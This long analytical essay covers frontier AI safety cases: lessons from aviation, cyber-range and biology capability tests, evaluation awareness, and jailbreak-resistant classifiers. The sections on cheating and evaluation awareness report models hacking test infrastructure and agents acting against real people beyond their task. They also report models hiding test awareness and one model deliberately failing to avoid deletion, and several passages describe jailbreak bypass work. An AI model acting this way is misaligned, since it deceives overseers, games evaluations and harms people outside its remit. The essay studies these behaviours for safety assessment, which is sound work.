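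AI developers could still borrow the airlines' practice of counting a survivable event that comes before the catastrophe. They might count attacks that get past one safeguard before another stops them. Such a count would be better than waiting for a disaster, but it would be less dependable than an engine shutdown rate, because a single published jailbreak could change it overnight and it would leave out undetected attacks.

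Old data are more useful when a design is stable. The FAA approves a particular combination of airframe and engine, which airlines may then fly for decades. Old data can still be useful when the design changes more often, as Waymo's software does. According to the 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues, Waymo uses data from earlier versions where they remain relevant to the new one's behaviour, and checks whether each release performs worse than the last. But every Waymo release does the same task, driving a car, while frontier developers replace their models every few months, and the new model may be able to do things that the old one couldn't. If it has gained the ability to help someone make a weapon, its predecessor's clean record is almost no evidence about how people will misuse that ability.

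Widening scope in steps also requires failures that are small enough to learn from and easy enough to reverse. A bad robotaxi crash might kill a few people, and the company can then take its cars off the road. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model quickly, but it can't recall instructions that an attacker has already copied. If the harm is a mass-casualty attack, the attack itself could be the first clear sign that the developer widened access too far. Stepwise widening therefore suits ordinary mistakes better than catastrophic misuse. For catastrophic misuse, it mostly tests how well the arrangements around the model work, such as how quickly staff notice and fix a bypass.

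### How safety cases have failed

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the preceding years, but had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

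Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. A long operating record is the sort of evidence that justifies widening scope, but here people took it as a reason not to look for hazards. The design had also changed during those years, and part of the danger came from refuelling equipment added after the aircraft entered service.

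Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their writers already believe. Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages this, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and to discount evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI and wants developers to concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires its writers to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

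One remedy is to have someone argue against the safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside it. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a risk case would be useless alongside a safety case. Safety case writers can also list the ways their argument might be wrong, which assurance engineers call defeaters, and answer each one.

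Waymo tries to reduce the bias by separating roles internally. Safety experts who did not develop or run the company's safety methods write the case, the people responsible for those methods check that it describes them correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. The company also had TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification firm, audit its safety case programme over several months (Waymo, 2025). Such an audit can show that a company follows a sound process, but it is weaker evidence that a particular release is safe. Outsiders have begun reviewing AI developers' risk arguments as well. Appointing an independent reviewer is not enough, however. The Nimrod project had one, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised its work too.

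Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, favour the approach but acknowledge that industries adopt it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Their effect is hard to isolate because such disasters usually lead to other reforms at the same time, and are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Trust in an AI safety case should therefore depend almost entirely on its evidence and reasoning.

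### What assurance engineers would change

*The BIG Argument* and the paper by Feakins and colleagues both criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Both come from the University of York, and Ibrahim Habli is an author of each, so they are not independent.

Habli and colleagues object that safety depends on context, which developers rarely specify for a general-purpose model. They would place the argument about the model inside a larger safety case for the system that uses it. They would define where and how that system will operate, then argue that it stays safe both within those conditions and if it strays outside them.

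A study of a model that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much a fixed use helps. One hazard the researchers identified was a sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the researchers altered the model's inputs and training objective, its rate fell to 8%, still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Because they knew what the model was for, the researchers could name the hazard, find a suitable comparison and reduce the problem, but a developer can't do this for every possible use of a chatbot.

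Habli and colleagues still see a need for some broad claims. They want high confidence that models don't display certain capabilities that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests. But they would assess the risk of harm once somebody has settled on a concrete use. In practice, the developer would make a general case about a limited set of dangerous capabilities, and organisations such as the hospital in the earlier example would make their own cases for relying on the model.

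Feakins and colleagues propose that developers define the system and its context at the start, identify the hazards, and derive safety requirements from them. They point out that aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but that testing is only one part of the engineering that makes an aircraft safe, which continues throughout its development. If AI companies followed this approach, they would choose the scope before training. A company planning to release a model to the public might, for instance, remove material about biological weapons from the training data instead of relying entirely on filters added later. Feakins and colleagues also question counting only catastrophes as hazards, since a chatbot that flatters its users could cause psychological harm well short of catastrophe.

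Requiring a safety case to address a concrete use works much better for a hospital than for deliberate misuse, where the attacker chooses the use and won't write a safety case for it. Feakins and colleagues' own worked example also has this problem. Its top-level goal, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, is about as broad as the claims they criticise, but the example covers only two hazards.

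The division of work implied by Habli and colleagues' approach also doesn't suit a free public assistant well. Many people may ask the assistant for medical advice without involving a hospital, so no other organisation would write the safety case for that use. The developer would have to write it, along with one for every other common use that could cause serious harm, or prevent those uses.

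## Experiments on whether risk can still be measured

To write any of these cases, a developer must measure what its model can do and how it behaves. Three of the five conditions for a broad claim depend on these measurements: the capability bound, behaviour that carries over from tests, and hazard coverage. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on all three, though far more of them concern capability than the search for hazards.

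### From a threat to a safety margin

Testers can't let a model carry out the attack they are worried about, so they test it on substitute tasks. Goemans and colleagues described how to do this in a cyber template published in November 2024. The developer starts with threat models, which describe who might attack what, and how. It uses these to design proxy tasks, which resemble part of the attack but are safe to run. It then chooses the test conditions and bases its argument about the risk on the results.

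Suppose the threat is a criminal with little technical skill who wants to lock up a company's computers for ransom. The criminal would have to get from one machine to control of the whole network, so the testers build a simulated company network and tell the model to take it over. They switch off the model's refusals, give it hacking tools and a generous budget, and run it several times. If it never succeeds, the developer argues that it couldn't help the criminal take over a real company's network either. To leave a safety margin for later improvements, the developer might make the simulated network easier to break into than a real one, or count the test as passed only if the model gets stuck well before the end.

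The inability argument works only while the model fails the test. A model that can't break into a weakly defended network almost certainly can't break into a strongly defended one. If it does break into the weak network, it might still be unable to break into a strong one, but the developer no longer has evidence of that. The developer then needs a harder test that the model still fails, but that is no harder than the real attack.

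A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need to record how far the model got and what stopped it, as well as whether it finished.

### How the bound lapsed in cybersecurity

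The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated networks of this kind, called cyber ranges. In 2026 models solved one after another.

| Range | Target | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 for a later version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Later version of Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
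| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The figures for the model's later version come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

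Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% in that setting, at 95% confidence.

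A capability bound needs a test that stays unsolved while the safety case is in force. Models solved this test the first time the institute used it, and the institute's chief executive said they had expected it to last much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the result. The range had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, but no passwords. The models had no internet access, and the institute had turned off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

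Because of these limits, the result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a well-defended company. But the limits don't restore the inability argument, which depends on a test that the model fails. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Even the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, put only a loose upper bound on its abilities, since the institute says the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

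*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more reassuring. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but it recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different tests and may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and the institute's configuration error helped the model. Still, a developer that had treated Irregular's finding as the upper limit of the model's abilities would have had to reconsider within months.

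Irregular's scores also show how a saturated test can hide a large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on the short network-attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded while Astra succeeded in every completed run. Both models scored about 50% on Irregular's tests of evading detection, so evasion may still be a weakness. Zero Energy couldn't test this because it had no defenders to evade.

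OpenAI's own ratings moved in the same direction. Its safety framework reserves the "Critical" rating for a model that can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but said it "cannot rule out" Critical for the upcoming Astra model, which an inability argument would have to do. In its November system card, OpenAI then rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the institute says its own results support that rating.

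Evaluators can restore some of a test's usefulness by refreshing it. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were outgrowing cyber benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Evaluators can again use the rebuilt version to distinguish better models from worse ones, but they can't use it to show that GPT-6 Astra is unable to exploit flaws, because the model exploited 39% of the recent ones.

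### Tests of longer work

METR measures a model's general capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, which narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

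Timing how long people take to complete tasks gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work, and the tasks could be too easy for new models within months.

By November METR had added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. METR's original data had shown a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A safety margin meant to last a year would have had to allow for roughly a threefold increase at the old rate. At the new rate it has to allow for a tenfold one. An upper bound 2.3 times the central estimate is equivalent to more than four months of progress at that rate, so measurement error alone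 could use up a short safety case's whole margin. (The time horizon mostly reflects software tasks, and a tenfold increase in it needn't mean a tenfold increase in danger.)

Models do less well where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result also matters for safety cases because it suggests that evaluators can't yet speed up their work by having models invent the tests. But this was one small exercise, and models have improved quickly at other research tasks.

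Some evidence about capability exists only inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusions from it.

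### Cheating and containment

A capability score is also valid only if the model did the task. The AI Security Institute has caught models cheating in its tests, and warns that its monitor probably misses some attempts. In one cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. If testers miss the cheating, they may credit the model with an ability it lacks. But discarding every run with cheating may lead them to underestimate the model, since getting around a test can take real hacking skill.

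Realistic tests can also endanger other people. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most testing resumed around the beginning of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but they make the model's situation less like an attacker's. The pause also interrupted the highest-risk measurements for several weeks, and a safety case that depended on them would have had to rely on older results during that time.

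### A laboratory test of help for novices

Most capability tests measure what the model can do alone. For biological weapons, a more relevant measure is how much the model helps a person working with real cells and equipment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on this (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques. They worked on five harmless tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies'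 safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though 68.8% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

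The study is evidence against inferring danger directly from benchmark scores. The models had done well on written biology tests, but participants struggled to get accurate answers from them, particularly about which DNA fragments to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. A developer who treated a high benchmark score as proof that novices could do the laboratory work would have overestimated the risk from these models.

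The models may still have given meaningful help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. An effect of that size could matter for a public release. If 1,000 similar novices worked under the same conditions, about 66 would complete the core tasks using the internet alone. The researchers' pooled estimate implies that about 87 would complete them with AI, with an uncertainty range of about 46 to 155.

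The result also applies only to people like the participants, who had four hours of training in using the models. Experienced biologists can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they might get more out of the same model. The experiment was also easier than a real attack in some respects, because participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a whole project. Hong and colleagues say that their results may be unsuitable as an estimate of the worst case.

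Finally, the trial tested the models available in the summer of 2025. It ended that August, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. A developer could use this trial to support an inability argument about mid-2025 models and novices, with a fairly wide margin of error. For a 2026 model, it would need a new trial or good evidence that the model gives novices no more help than the old ones did. Trials of this size take too long to repeat before every release, so one practical approach is to run them periodically and use the results to check quicker tests.

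### Whether behaviour in tests carries over

A model may deliberately do badly on a capability test, or behave better than usual in other tests. Both are more worrying when the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that its newer models often recognise tests too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua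 Bengio, also says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The model might consider that it is being tested without believing so, or believe so and behave no differently. It would also help to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If the rate there were also 96%, the suspicion would be much less of a problem, because the tests would resemble deployment in that respect.

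If a model suspects a test in most trials but is rarely suspicious in ordinary use, most of the test results come from conditions unlike ordinary use. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no harmful behaviour, but the model suspects a test in 960 of them. All 1,000 trials would support a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. Only the other 40 trials show how the model behaves without suspicion, and they support a limit of about 7%. The 960 results can't help testers distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because both models would produce them.

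Even the 40 may be too many, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the institute tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified fewer tests, 72%, but disclosed this more often, in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness. IAPS also describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

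One way round the problem is to examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Linear probes are simple classifiers that take this activity as input. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with public weights. The probes could separate test prompts from real deployment prompts, which suggests that the model represents the difference internally. They also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. The experiment covered only one model, which was much weaker than the frontier models of 2026. A successful probe also doesn't show that the distinction affects the model's behaviour, since the probe may be detecting a difference in style that has no such effect.

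Researchers can test whether a model behaves better because it is aware of being tested by changing that awareness. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it suggests that awareness itself was making the models look safer than they were. Testers can also use the method as a practical check, suppressing the awareness to see whether the model still behaves well. But the intervention may disturb other parts of the model or leave some awareness in place, so if the model does still behave well, testers have to show that the suppression worked.

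The other approach is to make tests more convincing. Models can detect a test from an implausible tool reply or inconsistent records in a company database, so testers need realistic tools and data. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use avoids the problem of a fake setting, although a company's own staff won't ask for everything that the public will. Monitoring also depends on overseers being able to follow what the model is doing, and the institute reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. For the strongest models, developers need both internal evidence and realistic tests, since neither yet comes close to showing how often a model will misbehave when it has detected no signs of a test.

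### Searching for hazards and estimating risk

All of these experiments concern hazards that somebody had already thought of. It is much harder to test whether the list of hazards is complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led by researchers at Oxford, covers the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds: scientists lack agreement, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people know what to do but don't do it well. More testing might resolve scientific disagreements, but it won't make companies follow accepted procedures.

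Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems, so they were not written with open-ended use in mind. The review also cautions that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them. A developer's list of hazards may likewise be short because the hazards are poorly understood.

By Waymo's practical measure, how often staff still discover new kinds of dangerous scenario, the search for AI hazards is still incomplete. The institute's August incident involved behaviour that its testers hadn't intended. On Zero Energy, the models carried out original security research, forming and testing their own hypotheses, which the institute said it hadn't seen in its ranges before. These are only a few episodes at one organisation, but if models still surprise an expert team in its own simulations, the team can't be confident that it has listed what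 they might do for millions of users.

Researchers have borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation to make the search for risks more systematic and to quantify the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), led by the non-profit SaferAI, presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, use AI systems' benchmark scores to estimate how the systems would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A computer then samples many combinations of these estimates to produce a range for the total risk.

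The ranges can become very wide. Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the analyst is 90% sure of each to within a factor of ten. The 90% range for the product then extends about 170-fold in either direction. A central estimate of one in a million per year would have a range from about 6 in a billion to about 1 in 6,000. Buhl and colleagues' example objective of 10⁻⁷ falls within this range, so the analyst couldn't say whether the system met it.

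Experiments can narrow some of the factors. The biology trial put the effect of AI on a typical task between 0.74 and 2.62, a much tighter range than a factor of ten either way, at least for the models and people tested. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both measured rates were lower, and they were nearly equal. Quantitative models that rely on such estimates could be badly wrong, although in this case the error was on the cautious side. Quantitative models that use benchmark scores also stop registering improvements in AI once the scores reach 100%.

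Quantitative models are more useful for comparing the risks of two scopes than for estimating the risk of either one. Suppose a developer is choosing between 3,000 vetted users and ten million members of the public. Many of the least certain factors, such as the damage from a successful attack, may be about the same for both. If so, they largely cancel out, and the comparison depends mainly on the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards. An analyst might reasonably conclude that public access is at least a hundred times riskier without knowing whether either option is safe enough.

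### Where measurement has kept up

Evaluators have kept up best at showing that a model has an ability. In November, they took a few days to find that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably take over a hardened simulated network. METR has roughly halved the upper end of its uncertainty about some models, and researchers now have direct evidence about novices in a laboratory, where before they had mostly written tests and forecasts. Researchers can also detect and alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so they can check behaviour that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

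An inability argument for open access depends on showing that a model lacks an ability, which has become harder. The institute's hardest cybersecurity test no longer establishes an upper limit on what OpenAI's strongest models can do. In biology, the best public trial covers models more than a year old. Evaluators are even further behind in measuring how models behave when they don't recognize that they are being tested, and in assessing hazards that nobody has listed. To offer one of the strongest models to the public, a developer therefore has to rely largely on safeguards, at least against cyberattacks.

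## Experiments on whether safeguards can support open access

A developer that can no longer use the inability argument can still defend public access with a safeguard or trustworthiness argument. Experiments on both have made clear progress since 2025, but the amount of access they support depends heavily on the type of harm.

### How the layers work together

Clymer and colleagues' misuse safety case uses a hypothetical deployment of a public AI assistant. If a user asks for help with a biological weapon, an input classifier, a separate AI model that looks for harmful requests, checks the message first. If the message gets through, the assistant's refusal training should lead it to decline. If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier reads the question and answer together and can block the reply. The system logs each blocked attempt, and repeated attempts lead to a suspension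 and then a ban. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account.

Refusals and classifiers make each attempt less likely to succeed, while bans and identity checks reduce the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and refusal were the only protection, an attacker who made ten attempts on Astra would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one answer. A ban after three attempts would cut that to 23%, provided the attacker couldn't return under another name. OpenAI also runs classifiers, searches for abuse after the fact and is more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

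Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company has put less emphasis on searching past conversations for misuse because the results weren't actionable enough. It relies more on paying outsiders to find weaknesses, and offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in some area. An average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025.

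### Cheaper classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the basis for Anthropic's current classifiers. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden content, had AI models generate many examples of each, and trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The system required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it hard to use in a commercial product.

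Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that classifiers miss some harmful exchanges when they judge requests and answers separately. They switched to a classifier that reads the answer in the context of the question, but this took more compute. To reduce this, they added a linear probe that checks the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. The probe reuses calculations the model has already made, so it adds almost no compute.

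| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

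A bypass counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Computing cost is no longer much of an obstacle. If the system in the first row added 23% to computing costs, as the 2025 version did, the newest would add less than 1%. Wrongful refusals are also rare on average. A service that received a billion requests a day and refused one in 2,000 would still refuse 500,000 a day, though some of those would be harmful. The mistakes probably affect mostly scientists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

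The evidence that the newest system is harder to bypass is weaker. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. In about 1,736 hours of testing the newest system, nobody got all eight answers at half the normal detail. But the third system in the table passed that test too, and experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme only tests safeguards against the people who choose to take part.

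Cunningham and colleagues also provide some evidence that layers that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same attacks. The probe and the classifier agreed less closely about which jailbreak attempts were harmful than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks.

Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. This adds a useful barrier against novices who can't spot the mistakes. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that others may reduce accuracy less.

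### How long experts need to find a bypass

In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

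The 2026 results don't show another increase on that scale. The institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. For Claude Fable 5, it developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. These figures aren't a proper time series, because the 40-fold increase was for biology and the GPT results were for cybersecurity. But they suggest that expert attackers still need hours or days, not months.

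The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also worked throughout long hacking tasks and didn't seem to reduce the model's performance, so a developer can't rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers too poor to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A safety case that relies on such a fix needs evidence that the fix worked.

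Six hours of expert work isn't much protection if an attacker can hire one. At $150 an hour, the work would cost $900. Few people have the skills, but one of them could sell the method to many others.

Some of the same models pass a cheaper kind of test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of published jailbreaking techniques and another 500 chosen by experts. They ran the tests in July, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these areas.

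| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen combinations that worked (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for both of the models with clean results. Timm and colleagues probably missed them because they left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. Their test is good evidence about attackers who try known tricks, but much weaker evidence about skilled ones. Even for known tricks, finding no successes in 1,000 random trials shows only that the success rate is likely to be at most about 0.3%. There are over 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could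 still work.

The contrast between models shows that safeguards can make a large difference, and that some companies haven't used methods their competitors have described publicly. An attacker whom one company stops may go to another. This reduces the good that careful developers can do, but it doesn't make their safety cases less sound.

Protection also varies between types of harm within the same model. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some kinds of request took about ten minutes to jailbreak because companies had concentrated on a few severe kinds of misuse. A developer therefore can't use strong results for biology as evidence that its safeguards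 work in general.

### Turning testers' hours into an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues propose a method that tries to use the time a jailbreak takes to judge whether a model is safe to release. Because a figure such as six hours isn't enough by itself, the method estimates how much time the safeguards add for a would-be attacker and how many attackers would give up before succeeding.

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards some harm. Testers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each tester completes and how long it takes. The testers keep their accounts throughout, but whenever the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

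Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version. If an attacker makes the same requests in the same order, the safeguards only add delay, so the chance of success after t + E days with safeguards equals the chance after t days without them, where E is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. To get the yearly risk, the developer averages this chance over how long attackers persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

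In an illustrative case, 20 novices a year attempt an attack. Each needs one answer from the assistant per day of work, and getting each answer past the safeguards takes an extra day, so two months with safeguards achieve as much as one month without them. Half a month with an assistant that has no safeguards gives a 0.1% chance of success.

| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with safeguards |
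|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 months | 20% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 months | 10% | 0.5% | 6% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.014 | 0.27 | 0.074 |

The unguarded assistant adds about 0.26 successful attacks a year and the guarded one adds 0.06, so the safeguards remove roughly three quarters of the extra risk. If each answer took three extra days instead of one, four months of work with the guarded assistant would achieve only what one month does with the unguarded one. Assuming a week of unguarded help achieves nothing, the success rates would then be the same as without the assistant, so the extra risk would disappear.

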